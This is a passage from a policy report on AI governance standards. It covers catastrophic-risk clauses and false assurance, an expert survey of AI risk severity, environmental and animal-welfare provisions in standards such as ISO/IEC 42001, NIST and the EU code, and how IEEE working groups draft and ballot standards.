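If a standard covers privacy, bias and security but not catastrophic risk, a manager who wants to avoid the subject can tell the board that the experts who wrote the standard evidently didn't think the risk was worth mentioning. The drafters may have run out of time, or assumed that the word "safety" was enough. But O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to treat established safety standards as a minimum against which to judge developers, and a company that has met the minimum can claim to have done its job.

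A vague requirement on catastrophic risk could be worse than none. Readers can see when a standard omits the subject, but a vague clause lets a company write one sentence and claim to have addressed it. Outsiders may already trust companies too much. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and questions, so they don't measure exactly how far confidence exceeds practice.

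O'Keefe and colleagues propose two partial remedies. A standard should forbid organisations to conclude that a system is safe because they have completed a checklist, and it should state how much it reduces the worst risks. Outside review would also help. Even with these measures, false assurance remains the strongest objection, because a careless company and a careful one can receive the same certificate. If a working group can agree only on a vague sentence about catastrophic risk, it would do better to state in the scope that the document does not address that risk and that the omission is not a judgement about how serious the risk is.

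### The MIT and Queensland survey

Saeri and colleagues, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries about the 24 subdomains of the MIT risk list. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Each expert rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of ratings ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

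For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that could occur over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody takes new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

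The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. With mitigations, five remained above 10 per cent and all 24 were at 5 per cent or more. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
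|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10 per cent were environmental harm, at 12 per cent, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 per cent.

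The survey is good evidence that many specialists consider mass harm from AI plausible within a few years. A working group could reasonably cite it to argue for adding weapons, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power to a standard's list of risks. It also weakens the case for strictly separating present harms from catastrophic ones, because false information is already a familiar problem and still ranks among the five most severe risks. The order of those five means little, since their averages differ by only 0.05.

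The percentages are much less useful for setting a standard's thresholds. They don't give the chance of a million deaths, because a loss of $100 billion or a severe political harm also counts as catastrophic. Adding up the 18 figures would count some disasters more than once, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe rather than measured frequencies. They warn that people who volunteer for the survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but those were for a much larger catastrophe of about 800 million deaths.

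The figures may not isolate the risk that AI adds, either. A commenter on Slattery's forum post about the study, *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asked how much the answers would change if the question covered all causes of harm. If the answers would barely change, some experts may have been rating dangers that exist with or without AI.

A standard also applies to one organisation at a time, whereas the survey covered the whole world. A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2 per cent a year, which would be alarming for a single company, but nearly all organisations contribute almost nothing to that risk. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", a group that combines standards bodies with governments and regulators. This supports asking more of large developers, but it doesn't show how much of the work standards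 bodies should do. The survey also didn't cover which measures would be effective.

### Four drafting options

A working group that wants to cover catastrophic risk could do it in four main ways.

| Option | Who has to act | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general clause, such as "consider catastrophic risks" | Every adopter | Names the danger and is easy to agree on | One empty sentence can satisfy it |
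| Requirements above a capability or impact threshold | Everyone answers a question, and a few do the rest | Puts the cost on those who could cause the harm, including users of AI | An organisation can argue that it falls below the threshold |
| An annex or profile | Those who choose to use it, unless the main text or a contract requires it | Has room for detailed tests | Adopters and auditors can ignore it if it is only guidance |
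| A separate standard for the most capable models | Developers of those models | Lets specialists write demanding rules | Leaves out power companies, hospitals and other users |

The general clause is the weakest option for preventing false assurance. A separate standard is more promising. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a new body devoted to the safety of very powerful AI, with free documents and fast updates. They say US antitrust law gives special protection to genuine standard-setting, which makes it less risky for rival laboratories to work on safety together. But a commenter on their post, evidently Cihon, warns that standards rarely influence the organisations at the front of a field and mostly spread those organisations' practices to everyone else.

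The best combination is probably a threshold in the general standard and a separate profile for the technical tests. The threshold would cover organisations that only use AI, and the working group could update the profile without revising the general standard. NIST's framework already has profiles of this kind, including the one on general-purpose AI that Barrett and colleagues first proposed in 2022.

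### A sample clause

This clause is an illustration of the second option, and no standards body has proposed it.

> The organisation shall determine, every year and before any change that gives a system new abilities or access, whether either of two conditions applies, and shall record its reasons. The first condition is that the failure or misuse of an AI system it uses or supplies could credibly contribute to 100 or more deaths, or cut off an essential service in several cities. The second is that it develops or modifies a model that could credibly give someone substantial help in causing such harm, or cause it by acting outside human control. If either condition applies, the governing body shall decide in advance what result or event will make the organisation stop developing, releasing or using the system, or switch to a tested fallback. An independent expert shall review this limit and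 the evidence for it. If the limit is reached, the organisation shall not resume until an independent expert confirms that it has reduced the risk. The organisation shall not present conformity with this clause as evidence that a system is safe.

The figure of 100 deaths comes from the survey's severity scale, where "severe" harm starts just above 99 casualties and includes several cities without power. The figure is far below the scale's catastrophic level because an organisation should start examining a risk before it is sure how bad the outcome could be. It only triggers an examination and does not imply that 99 deaths are acceptable. Choosing the figure is still a value judgement, though a smaller one than choosing an acceptable level of risk. In a recommended practice like IEEE 2863, the whole clause could only be advice.

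A small clothes shop uses a rented chatbot and a program that predicts how many coats to order. The capability condition doesn't apply because the shop hasn't developed or modified a model. Under the impact condition, an auditor might object that a customer could ask the chatbot how to make a poison. The shop can answer that the supplier blocks such questions and that the chatbot gives customers nothing they couldn't get from the supplier's own public service. The manager records this in a short paragraph and rereads it the next year. Guidance alongside the clause should say that this is enough, because otherwise some shops will pay a consultant to write a 20-page document.

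A power-grid operator that uses a bought-in AI system to balance supply and demand across three cities meets the impact condition, even though it has never trained a model. Its board might decide that staff must take over if the system issues two unsafe instructions in a day. The clause allows a tested fallback because switching the system off abruptly could itself cause a blackout. The reviewer could be an engineer from another grid company, who would probably ask whether the fallback relies on the same AI supplier.

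The clause deals less well with a fault that affects many operators at once. If the same failure would kill 40 people in each of ten regions, each operator could correctly report that its own system would cause fewer than 100 deaths, although the total would be 400. The reference to essential services would cover some of these cases. For the rest, a regulator or the supplier would have to add up the effects across customers.

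The hypothetical developer with the biology model meets the capability condition. Limiting the assessment to its hospital assistant would not exempt it, because the clause applies to any model it develops. Its board must set a stopping point before the test results arrive. The board could still choose a very lax one, but an outside expert would see both the stopping point and the evidence, and the developer could not resume work simply by deciding to tolerate more risk.

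A developer can most easily avoid the independent review by answering no in step 1, because the review begins only after a yes. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could check that the developer had recorded its reasons, but might not know enough biology to challenge them. The working group could instead send every developer above a set threshold of training computation straight to step 2, much as SB 53 uses such a threshold to define a frontier model. However, the threshold would go out of date, and a small model trained only on biological data could be dangerous even if it were far below the threshold.

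## Deciding how far to include the environment, animals and other non-humans

The sample clause on catastrophic risk covers only human deaths and lost essential services. An AI system that helped a mining company poison a lake would trigger the clause only if people died or several cities lost their water. A general standard should probably also cover effects on the environment and animals, both from running an organisation's AI and from what people use it for. The organisation should also record whether it counts such harm for its own sake. But a standard shouldn't specify how many animal lives equal one human life, because there is no agreed way to work that out.

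### Three reasons to count damage to a river

An organisation can take damage to a river into account because it harms people, because it harms the organisation, or because the river and its animals have intrinsic value, meaning they matter for their own sake. These reasons often, but not always, support the same decision.

Suppose a company wants to build an AI data centre in a dry region and cool it with river water. All the numbers here are invented. In summer, the lower river would cause three problems:

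- A town of 5,000 people downstream would run short of drinking water.
- The regulator might shut the data centre for a month. The chance of this is 20 per cent, and it would cost the company $10 million.
- A species of fish that lives only in this stretch of river would probably die out.

The company has two possible remedies. It could spend $1 million on a pipeline to supply the town from a reservoir. Or it could cool the building with air, which would leave the water in the river but cost $5 million more.

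If the company counts only its own losses, the expected cost of a shutdown is 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million, so air cooling is not worth the money. The pipeline might be worth it, because if it calmed the regulator enough to cut the chance of a shutdown to 5 per cent, it would save an expected $1.5 million and pay for itself.

If the company also counts harm to people, it should make sure the town has water even if the regulator would never have acted. The fish would still die out, and their loss would count for something only if people ate them or cared about them.

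If the company gives the fish intrinsic value, the pipeline solves only part of the problem and the company has to consider air cooling or another site. It could still decide that $5 million is too much, because intrinsic value can be limited, but it would have to give a reason. Air cooling might also use more electricity, which would add to climate change if the power came from gas.

The pipeline can be used to test a standard's wording. If building it would fully meet the requirements as written, the standard protects people or the organisation but not the river.

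### The footprint of AI and the uses of AI

AI's footprint is the energy, water, minerals and waste involved in building and running it, including in data centres. *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics* (Baum and Owe, 2023) distinguishes this footprint from what AI could do to protect the environment. Harmful uses of AI are likewise separate from its footprint.

Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) find in *AI Ethics Guidelines* that when ethics guidelines mention the environment, they usually discuss the energy and water that data centres consume, or the damage that AI-run infrastructure could do if it malfunctioned. An assessment limited to these subjects can miss AI's larger effect on the environment.

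An egg producer might install cameras and microphones to monitor its hens. The software runs on one computer in the barn, so its environmental footprint is tiny. It can listen for coughing day and night, which no farmer could do, so sick birds may get treatment sooner. But it may also let the producer keep more hens in less space with fewer staff. Coghlan and colleagues warn that AI could help multi-storey indoor farms to grow, and that monitoring improves welfare only if someone acts on the results. They also worry that people will care less about farm animals once machines do most of the work.

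People who develop these systems can easily overlook such effects. *Seen but overlooked* (Giersberg, 2026) reports that animal scientists often consider a camera wholly good for the animals because it doesn't touch them and they don't notice it. When farmers and scientists raise ethical concerns about AI, such as privacy or fairness, they usually mean the farmer's privacy and fairness to the farmer.

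Farming also connects animal welfare to catastrophic risk. Some kinds of intensive farming raise the chance that a new disease will pass from animals to humans and start a pandemic. AI that made such farms cheaper could increase that risk, although AI that spotted sick animals early could reduce it. I know of no provision in the main standards that would prompt an assessor to consider this risk, since it involves neither a weapon nor a model out of control.

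Resource extraction raises the same issue. An AI system that helps an oil company find a new field could cause far more emissions than training it did. A model with a large footprint could also be worth having if it helped scientists replace animal experiments or cut emissions elsewhere. An assessor needs to know both the footprint and the effects of use, but this information is usually held by different organisations. In the oil example, the developer knows how much electricity training took and the oil company knows what it plans to drill.

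### Provisions in the existing documents

| Document | Environment | Animals and other non-humans |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2863 | "Stewardship and environmental sustainability" is among the principles | No keyword names them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations must determine whether climate change is relevant. The annexes mention environmental impact | Not separately included in the required impact assessment |
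| ISO/IEC 42005 | Enters through effects on individuals and societies | Enter the same way |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Named as part of harm to an ecosystem | No separate mention of their welfare |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Has a category for environmental impacts, mainly from computing | Enter through harm to ecosystems |
| EU code | An example of a further risk, and serious harm is reportable | "Non-human welfare" is an example of a further risk |
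| SB 53 | Counts only through injury to people or loss of property | Count the same way |

"Stewardship" usually means looking after something on someone else's behalf, but IEEE SA's keywords don't specify whose. A board could read the stewardship principle in IEEE 2863 as a duty to future generations or to the environment itself. The "well-being" principle could include animals, but IEEE's earlier work offers little support for that reading. According to Coghlan and colleagues, its guidelines of about 250 pages, *Ethically Aligned Design*, mention consequences for animals in the introductory material but not in the ethical principles.

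A company could answer yes to ISO/IEC 42001's yes-or-no question about climate change merely because floods threaten its offices. The impact assessment covers individuals, groups and societies, so it would count damage to a river through the effects on people, such as those in a nearby town. Annex B's guidance on societal impacts does list environmental sustainability, including natural resources and greenhouse gases, and Annex C offers environmental impact as a possible objective. Adopting that objective would matter, because the standard's risk assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives. Even then, the company could decide to value the river only for the town's sake.

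NIST's framework lists natural resources, the environment and the planet under harm to an ecosystem. That wording is broad enough to cover animals such as fish, but it doesn't say whether they matter for their own sake. The framework's Core is narrower, since its subcategory on the environment, Measure 2.12, concerns the environmental footprint of training and managing models. The Generative AI Profile has a similar focus. It suggests measuring or estimating the energy and water used to train and run a model, and checking whether carbon offset schemes work. It also says there is no agreed method for estimating the environmental impact of generative AI. The US government's instruction to remove references to climate change could weaken some of these provisions in the next revision.

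The EU code goes furthest on animals. Coghlan and colleagues report that "non-human welfare" was added to its examples of systemic risk after people argued for including risks to animals. The AI Act does not mention risks to animals. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes the code's third draft, which listed risks to the environment and to non-human welfare under "society as a whole". The article objects that this list, which also included discrimination and privacy, was entirely optional. The final code still leaves the environment and non-human welfare out of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

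A provider could also argue for leaving animals out. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) reproduces the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market, due to either the model's reach or negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The provider could say that the suffering of hens in a barn is not an effect on society. The code's reference to non-human welfare is a good counterargument, but it is only a short example and is unlikely to settle the dispute.

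The code's incident-reporting rules cover serious harm to property and the environment, but they cover animals only under those general terms. If a fault in a model killed a million farmed hens, the signatory might have to report it as property damage, while a fault that killed wild birds might count as environmental damage. No category covers animal suffering that neither kills the animals nor costs their owner money.

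### Owe and Baum's survey of AI ethics

Seth Baum, who asked NIST to cover global catastrophes, has also joined Andrea Owe, a colleague at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), in arguing for including non-humans. Owe and Baum (2021), in *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, examined how far the field of AI ethics values non-humans for their own sake. Their study covered academic research, statements of principles, and projects to build or govern AI, drawing partly on collections from earlier surveys. The percentages are calculated from the main counts in Owe's (2021) summary of the paper.

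| Material | Number examined | No attention to non-humans |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of AI ethics principles | 84 | 76 (90%) |
| Projects to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human-level abilities | 45 | 40 (89%) |
| Chapters of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* | 44 | 38 (86%) |
| Chapters of the anthology *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 17 | 13 (76%) |

The two books' only dedicated discussion of non-humans was about the moral status of AI itself. Neither book had a chapter on animals or the natural environment.

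A later paper by the same pair, *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe* (Baum and Owe, 2023), repeats the result for principles but gives a different count for book chapters, with 8 of 34 addressing non-humans. Because of this discrepancy, the figure for principles is safer to cite. Baum and Owe add that only 10 of 82 publications on AI and sustainability treated non-humans as having intrinsic moral significance, so even writers on sustainability mostly had human interests in mind.

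These counts are at least five years old, and they cover ethics documents rather than management standards. Documents that don't mention animals also may not have excluded them deliberately. Baum and Owe think the neglect may be a temporary oversight, but it had not ended by 2026. Coghlan and colleagues found that the G20's principles don't mention animals, and they report that Microsoft's and Google's guidelines typically omit them too. The OECD's principles mention "people and planet", which could include animals but doesn't require anyone to consider them.

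Owe and Baum's argument for change begins with the fact that humans are animals and part of nature. Things that people value for their own sake in humans, such as life and welfare, also exist in other species, so valuing welfare in a human but not in a pig is an unfair bias unless a relevant difference justifies it. Owe and Baum add that some things that may have intrinsic value, such as biodiversity, are not human attributes. Anyone who counts only humans must reject all these arguments, and Owe and Baum consider doing so untenable.

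The argument is strong for pain, because it is hard to explain why pain should matter only in one species. It is weaker for biodiversity, because a critic can deny that variety has value apart from the creatures that enjoy it. It also leaves open the practical question of how much weight non-humans should have relative to humans. According to GCRI's page on the paper, Owe and Baum set that question aside to call for a more basic improvement.

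Two of Owe and Baum's five suggestions would fit easily into an organisational standard. One is to state the intrinsic value of non-humans in ethics principles. The other is to account for unintended harm to non-humans when deciding which AI systems to develop and use, and to accept sufficient harm as a reason not to use a system. This resembles a stopping rule, although they leave "sufficient" undefined. The other three concern further research, choosing projects that benefit non-humans, and designing AI systems that take account of non-human interests.

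### "AI for the world" and the interests of AI systems

Baum and Owe (2023) respond to projects with names such as "AI for people" and "AI for humanity". They welcome the idea that AI should serve the public rather than its developers, but propose "AI for the world" or "AI for the universe" instead.

Part of their case is about present harms, such as the energy large models consume. The rest is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If such a system escaped human control, how good the outcome was could depend heavily on whether its designers had made it give weight to non-humans. This concern is relevant to the few companies that might build such a system, but it gives other organisations, such as an egg producer or a bank, no reason to change what they do.

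Baum and Owe also identify a technical problem. Some methods for giving AI good values infer what people want from their behaviour, and these methods may not reveal what a cow wants. They mention proxy schemes, in which something else represents the interests of animals or future people, but say that researchers still need to work out how to build these schemes into real systems.

Their suggested principle is too demanding for a management standard. It would make the main objective of AI "to enhance the wellbeing and flourishing of all sentient life and the natural environment". A hospital's scheduling software has a more modest purpose, and no auditor could check it against that aim. The Montréal Declaration, a set of principles that grew out of citizen deliberations in 2017, states that AI "must permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings". This is easier to meet, because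 a system can permit well-being to grow without promoting it.

"Non-human" can also include AI systems. Baum and Owe think that AI could have intrinsic value, especially more advanced future forms such as emulations of a human brain. Coghlan and colleagues, however, say that existing computers cannot be wronged because they are not sentient, meaning they feel nothing, such as pain or pleasure. They read "non-human welfare" in the EU code as animal welfare, though the words could literally cover an AI system. A working group that wanted to protect animals would be wise to name them, since a vague phrase could lead to a much harder argument about machines.

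### Bias against animals

AI systems can treat animals badly through what they write and what they fail to recognise. Coghlan and colleagues point to language models that describe some animals as worthless, disgusting or mere pests. Such descriptions predate AI, but a popular chatbot can repeat them to millions of people. One possible source is language itself. The GCRI page cites research in ecolinguistics, the study of how language shapes people's relationship with nature, which found that English is biased towards humans over non-humans.

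An organisation could test for this by asking a model the same questions about a dog and a pig, such as whether each feels fear or whether it would be wrong to confine it for life. Differences between the answers would be easy to find but hard to judge, because discrimination law gives auditors a benchmark for unequal treatment of people, while the law itself treats dogs and pigs differently. The link between a chatbot's wording and harm to farm animals is also uncertain. Baum and Owe called the whole subject underexplored.

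Recognition errors are less controversial. Conservation workers use traps that identify an animal's species and poison invasive ones. If a trap mistakes a protected animal for a pest and poisons it, both conservation workers and animal advocates would call that a failure. A standard could require accuracy tests for such systems without taking a position on the moral status of invasive animals.

### Objections to counting non-humans

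People disagree about whether animals matter morally, and standards bodies depend on agreement. Some philosophers have held that only beings that can reason have intrinsic value. Coghlan and colleagues reply that some humans with severe mental impairments cannot reason either, yet nobody concludes that they lack value. Giersberg points out that many countries have animal welfare laws, so they already accept that animal interests count to some extent. A standard can build on that agreement, but it could not reasonably require companies to treat a hen's interests as equal to a person's. Coghlan and colleagues accept that guideline writers may choose moderate wording to win wider support.

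The objection that there is no agreed measure is harder to answer. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) surveys theories that place intrinsic value in life, wellbeing, species, ecosystems, diversity, aesthetic quality or everything. These theories can conflict. The poison trap may save a rare species of bird by making thousands of rats suffer, so someone who values species would install it and someone who values the wellbeing of each animal might not. Telling an organisation to "consider non-humans" does not settle whether it should install the trap.

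Large numbers make the problem worse. If an AI-guided sprayer kills ten billion insects and an assessor counts each one as one-millionth as important as a person, the spraying counts as much as 10,000 human deaths. At one-billionth, it counts as much as ten. As with tiny probabilities of extinction, the answer depends on a number that nobody can justify. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on moral standing, takes seriously the possibility that the combined interests of insects or AI systems could outweigh those of humans, if they can have experiences.

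Existing forms of oversight work without such a number. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard that Cihon studied, requires organisations to identify how they affect their surroundings, including plants and animals, and decide which effects are significant. It doesn't require them to measure a lost wetland and a polluted well in the same unit. In many countries, researchers who use animals must first submit their plans to an animal ethics committee, which checks that they have minimised the harm or can justify it. The committee can reject a painful experiment with little scientific value without deciding how much a mouse matters compared with a human.

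ISO 14001 and animal ethics committees both have weaknesses as precedents. Under ISO 14001, the organisation chooses its own criteria, much as it does under ISO/IEC 42001, and critics consider animal ethics committees too lenient. These committees also review experiments on specific animals in one laboratory, so they would struggle to assess a general-purpose model whose customers include both vets and poachers. Committee review is much better suited to a company that makes farm software. Coghlan and colleagues suggest similar bodies to act as guardians for animal data and for AI models trained on it.

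Another objection is that organisations owe their duties to people. A company's directors answer to its owners, and a public hospital exists to treat patients. Coghlan and colleagues reply that protecting animals does not always burden people much and often helps them, for example by reducing the risk of disease. That is true, but in the data-centre example someone has to pay $5 million for the air cooling. The objection shows that human interests can outweigh those of the fish, but it doesn't justify leaving the fish out of the assessment, just as a company's duty to its owners doesn't justify ignoring the town.

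The competition for attention involves both sympathy and time. The philosopher Mary Midgley rejected the idea that compassion is scarce and must be rationed, and Coghlan and colleagues note that early campaigners for animals also fought for women and children. A screening question like the one for catastrophic risk would limit the time needed. A law firm with an AI drafting assistant could answer it in a sentence, and only organisations such as farms, mines, laboratories and data-centre operators would have much to assess.

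Critics of ethics guidelines would expect companies to mention animals in their policies without changing what they do. Coghlan and colleagues take this concern seriously, citing a study in which engineers and students who had just read ethical guidance answered ethical questions no differently. But they also describe how wording in a voluntary document can carry over into a stronger one. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines asked developers to consider risks to the environment and to animals, and advocates later used those guidelines to support including non-human welfare in the EU code. Employees can also use such wording. Google staff who opposed a military AI project quoted the company's public commitments, with some success at first.

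### Standards still in development

None of the projects that deal directly with this subject would fill the gap in the general standards. The table, except for its last row, is based on a July 2026 IEEE list.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE P7019 | AI and Earth law | In development |
| IEEE P7010.1 | Environmental, social and governance goals and corporate responsibility | In development |
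| IEEE P7021 | Ethical AI in long-term climate projections | In development |
| IEEE P3469 | Accounting for environmental liability in systems engineering | In development |
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | Environmental sustainability of AI systems | Published technical report |

P7010.1 will be a recommended practice. It follows IEEE 7010, which is about assessing the effects of AI on human well-being. Environmental, social and governance reporting often serves investors interested in risks to a company, so the final text may focus on harm to people and to the organisation. The ISO/IEC document is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so an auditor cannot require a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 to follow it.

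P7019 is the only one of these projects that starts from intrinsic value. It draws on Earth law, a legal movement which holds that the environment has a right to exist, thrive and regenerate, whatever its use to humans. The project aims to show how AI can support Earth law and to govern that AI according to the same principles. IEEE approved it on 26 September 2024, and the working group was due to begin in January 2025.

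However, the project page for IEEE's *Standard for the Implementation and Governance of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* limits it to systems used for environmental protection, monitoring and compliance. It would cover a sensor network that tracks pollution in a river, but not the egg producer's cameras, the oil company's software or an ordinary data centre, even if the data centre dried up that river.

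Its most useful idea for a general standard is that someone should represent natural entities such as rivers. In an interview with IEEE, the working group's chair, Andre Uhl, describes the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. Two human guardians act for it, one chosen by the Whanganui iwi, the Māori group with ancestral ties to the river, and the other by the government. Uhl suggests that AI could help the guardians by monitoring the river's health and forecasting the effects of proposed projects.

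Hens, like most rivers, have no guardians, but Giersberg suggests that animal welfare scientists, behavioural biologists, vets, ethicists and specialist organisations could jointly represent animals when people discuss how to develop and use AI. Researchers can sometimes also let animals try a technology, such as an automatic feeder, and observe how they respond. An organisation that has adopted IEEE 2863 could use either approach under its process for identifying and engaging stakeholders. The data-centre company, for example, could ask a freshwater biologist to speak for the fish. It could then record the biologist's objections and have the board answer them in writing before approving the water cooling.

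## How working groups decide what goes into a standard

The best time to get a clause on catastrophic risk into an IEEE standard is before the ballot, while the working group is still agreeing on the scope and writing the first drafts. In the first ballot, a newcomer can still get the text changed by proposing exact wording that fits the scope. Once 75 per cent of voters approve the text, the group can refuse to discuss new subjects. At ISO and IEC, a newcomer also has to persuade a national standards body to take up the proposal.

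Suppose a hospital engineer wants IEEE 2863 to include this sentence: "The governing body should decide, before testing begins, which result would stop the release of an AI system." The table shows where the engineer could propose it.

| Stage at IEEE | Who can take part | Cost | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project authorisation | People active in the parent committee or a study group | Time, and sometimes a meeting fee | A scope that mentions severe harm |
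| Drafting | Anyone with an interest in the subject | Time, and sometimes a meeting fee | Bringing finished text to meetings |
| Ballot | Members of the balloting group | IEEE SA membership or a fee for each ballot | A "no" vote with specific wording |
| Public review | Anyone, without a vote | The price of the draft | Specific wording |
| Board approval | IEEE's Standards Board | None for the engineer | Evidence that the group broke the rules |

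### Authorisation and drafting

An IEEE project begins with a project authorisation request, a form that states what the document will cover. The Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee, which oversees IEEE 2863, decides whether to send the request to the Standards Board. IEEE SA lets a group meet before it submits a request, but normally for no more than six months. Once the board approves the project, the group has four years to finish unless it gets an extension.

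The engineer would first need the committee to open a revision of 2863. That could take years, because an IEEE standard can stay active for ten years without one, in this case until 2036. The group could then reject the engineer's sentence as out of scope if the revision covered only updated references to recent laws, though this would be much harder if the scope mentioned severe harm.

IEEE SA's *Policies and Procedures for Standards Development for the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* (2020) gives anyone with a "direct and material interest" the right to state a position, have the committee consider it, and appeal if the outcome harms them. To vote in the committee, a participant must have attended two of its last four meetings, in person or online, for at least half of each. Each working group also has its own written rules, which are worth requesting too.

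Drafting meetings are open to all interested parties. Participants must disclose their employer and other affiliations, and those who don't cannot gain voting rights. At this stage the engineer can explain the sentence in person, find out who objects and reword it on the spot. The main drawback is how long drafting takes. The group behind 2863 took more than six years to finish.

IEEE also offers a trial-use standard, which lasts up to three years and is meant partly for technologies too new for settled rules. This format could suit detailed tests for dangerous capabilities, because specialists still disagree about the methods. However, a trial-use standard needs the same authorisation and ballot as any other, and it becomes inactive at the end of its trial period unless a new project turns it into a full standard.

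### Who gets a vote

When the draft is ready, IEEE invites people to join a balloting group, which is separate from the working group. The invitation must stay open for at least 15 days, and IEEE SA recommends 30. It goes to people who have registered an interest in the subject, so the engineer should register well in advance. According to IEEE SA, non-members can take part by paying a fee for that ballot. Nobody can join after voting starts, even for later rounds.

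People without a vote can still comment. A 60-day public review begins when the first ballot opens, and the working group has to consider every comment and reply to it.

Under IEEE rules, no interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the balloting group. Members choose their own category based on their technical background, so colleagues from one AI company could legitimately choose different ones. IEEE therefore also requires the parent committee to watch for dominance by a single organisation and report it to the Standards Board.

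### The ballot arithmetic

A draft has to pass three tests:

1. At least 75 per cent of the balloting group return a vote.
2. Abstentions make up less than 30 per cent of the returned votes.
3. At least 75 per cent of those voting "yes" or "no" approve, leaving out any "no" vote without a comment.

Suppose 64 of a group's 80 members return ballots, and 6 of those abstain. The return rate is 80 per cent and the abstention rate is about 9 per cent, so the draft passes the first two tests. If every member who votes against the draft submits a comment, it needs 75 per cent of the remaining 58 votes. That is 43.5, so 44 members must approve.

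| Votes for and against | Approval rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 44 to 14 | 44 ÷ 58 = 75.9% | Passes |
| 43 to 15 | 43 ÷ 58 = 74.1% | Fails |
| 43 to 15, but one opponent gives no comment | 43 ÷ 57 = 75.4% | Passes |

The group can also treat a "no" vote as one without a comment if it rules all of the voter's comments out of scope and explains why. A "no" vote from someone who writes only about the ethics of building superintelligence could therefore lose its effect. The group must explain any such decision to the committee that reviews the ballot for the Standards Board.

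The one-third limit prevents a single interest from passing a standard alone, but not from blocking one. In a group of 80, one category can have 26 members, and 15 of them could defeat the draft in the example. AI developers could use this power to keep out a strict clause, and safety researchers could use it to delay a standard that ignored severe harm.

A draft can also pass with the active support of well under half the group. If only 60 of the 80 members return ballots and 17 of those abstain, 33 approvals are enough to pass the draft against 10 "no" votes. A few committed people can therefore affect the result, especially in a small ballot. If ten people all vote "yes" or "no", three "no" votes with comments would stop the draft.

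### Comments that succeed

A comment resolution group, which is all or part of the working group, decides how to answer each comment. IEEE SA (2025) allows three answers. "Accepted" means the group adopts the proposed change exactly, "revised" means it makes a different change, and "rejected" means it makes no change. A question cannot be "accepted" because it contains no text for the editor to insert.

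The engineer could phrase the proposal in several ways:

| Invented comment | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| "The standard ignores existential risk." | Probably rejected if the group cannot tell what change the engineer wants |
| "Under life cycle oversight, add: 'The governing body should decide, before testing begins, which result would stop the release of an AI system.' The process tells boards to oversee releases but not when to refuse one." | A good chance of "accepted" or "revised" |
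| "I agree with the previous comment about stopping a release." | May be rejected if it adds no new reason |

The group can't reject the first comment merely because it proposes no wording, but it could say that it doesn't understand the request. The third shows why a letter-writing campaign is a poor use of effort, since the group can give the same answer to twenty copies of the same argument. Twenty "no" votes, however, would be a serious problem for the group.

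The engineer's comment has more influence with a "no" vote than with a "yes" vote. The working group has to consider the comment either way, but it must also make a reasonable attempt to resolve an objection behind a "no" vote. If it fails, it sends the objection, the voter's name and its own reply to the whole balloting group, and other members can then change their votes. But a "no" vote may delay an otherwise useful standard, so it makes most sense when the omission is serious.

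The group may discuss a compromise with the engineer, but it must not pressure them. IEEE SA gives the example of discouraging someone from voting "no" by saying that a "no" vote would cancel the project. The group also must not promise to include the sentence in a future revision.

Until the draft reaches 75 per cent approval, voters can comment on any part of it. After that, they can comment only on text that has changed, is affected by a change, or is the subject of an unresolved objection. The engineer should propose the sentence in the first ballot, because in a later round the group could reply that it will keep the comment in case there is another revision.

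Every substantive change requires another vote, which lasts at least ten days. One objector can't prolong the voting indefinitely, because it ends when the group decides to make no more substantive changes and nobody raises a new objection that they say the group must satisfy.

The Standards Board then receives the result, the unresolved objections and the group's replies. Its review committee checks how the group handled the ballot. The engineer can appeal only on procedure, and must first go through the parent committee's own appeals process. The engineer could appeal if the group never answered the comment, but not because it answered and disagreed.

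### How IEEE 2863 changed between 2020 and 2026

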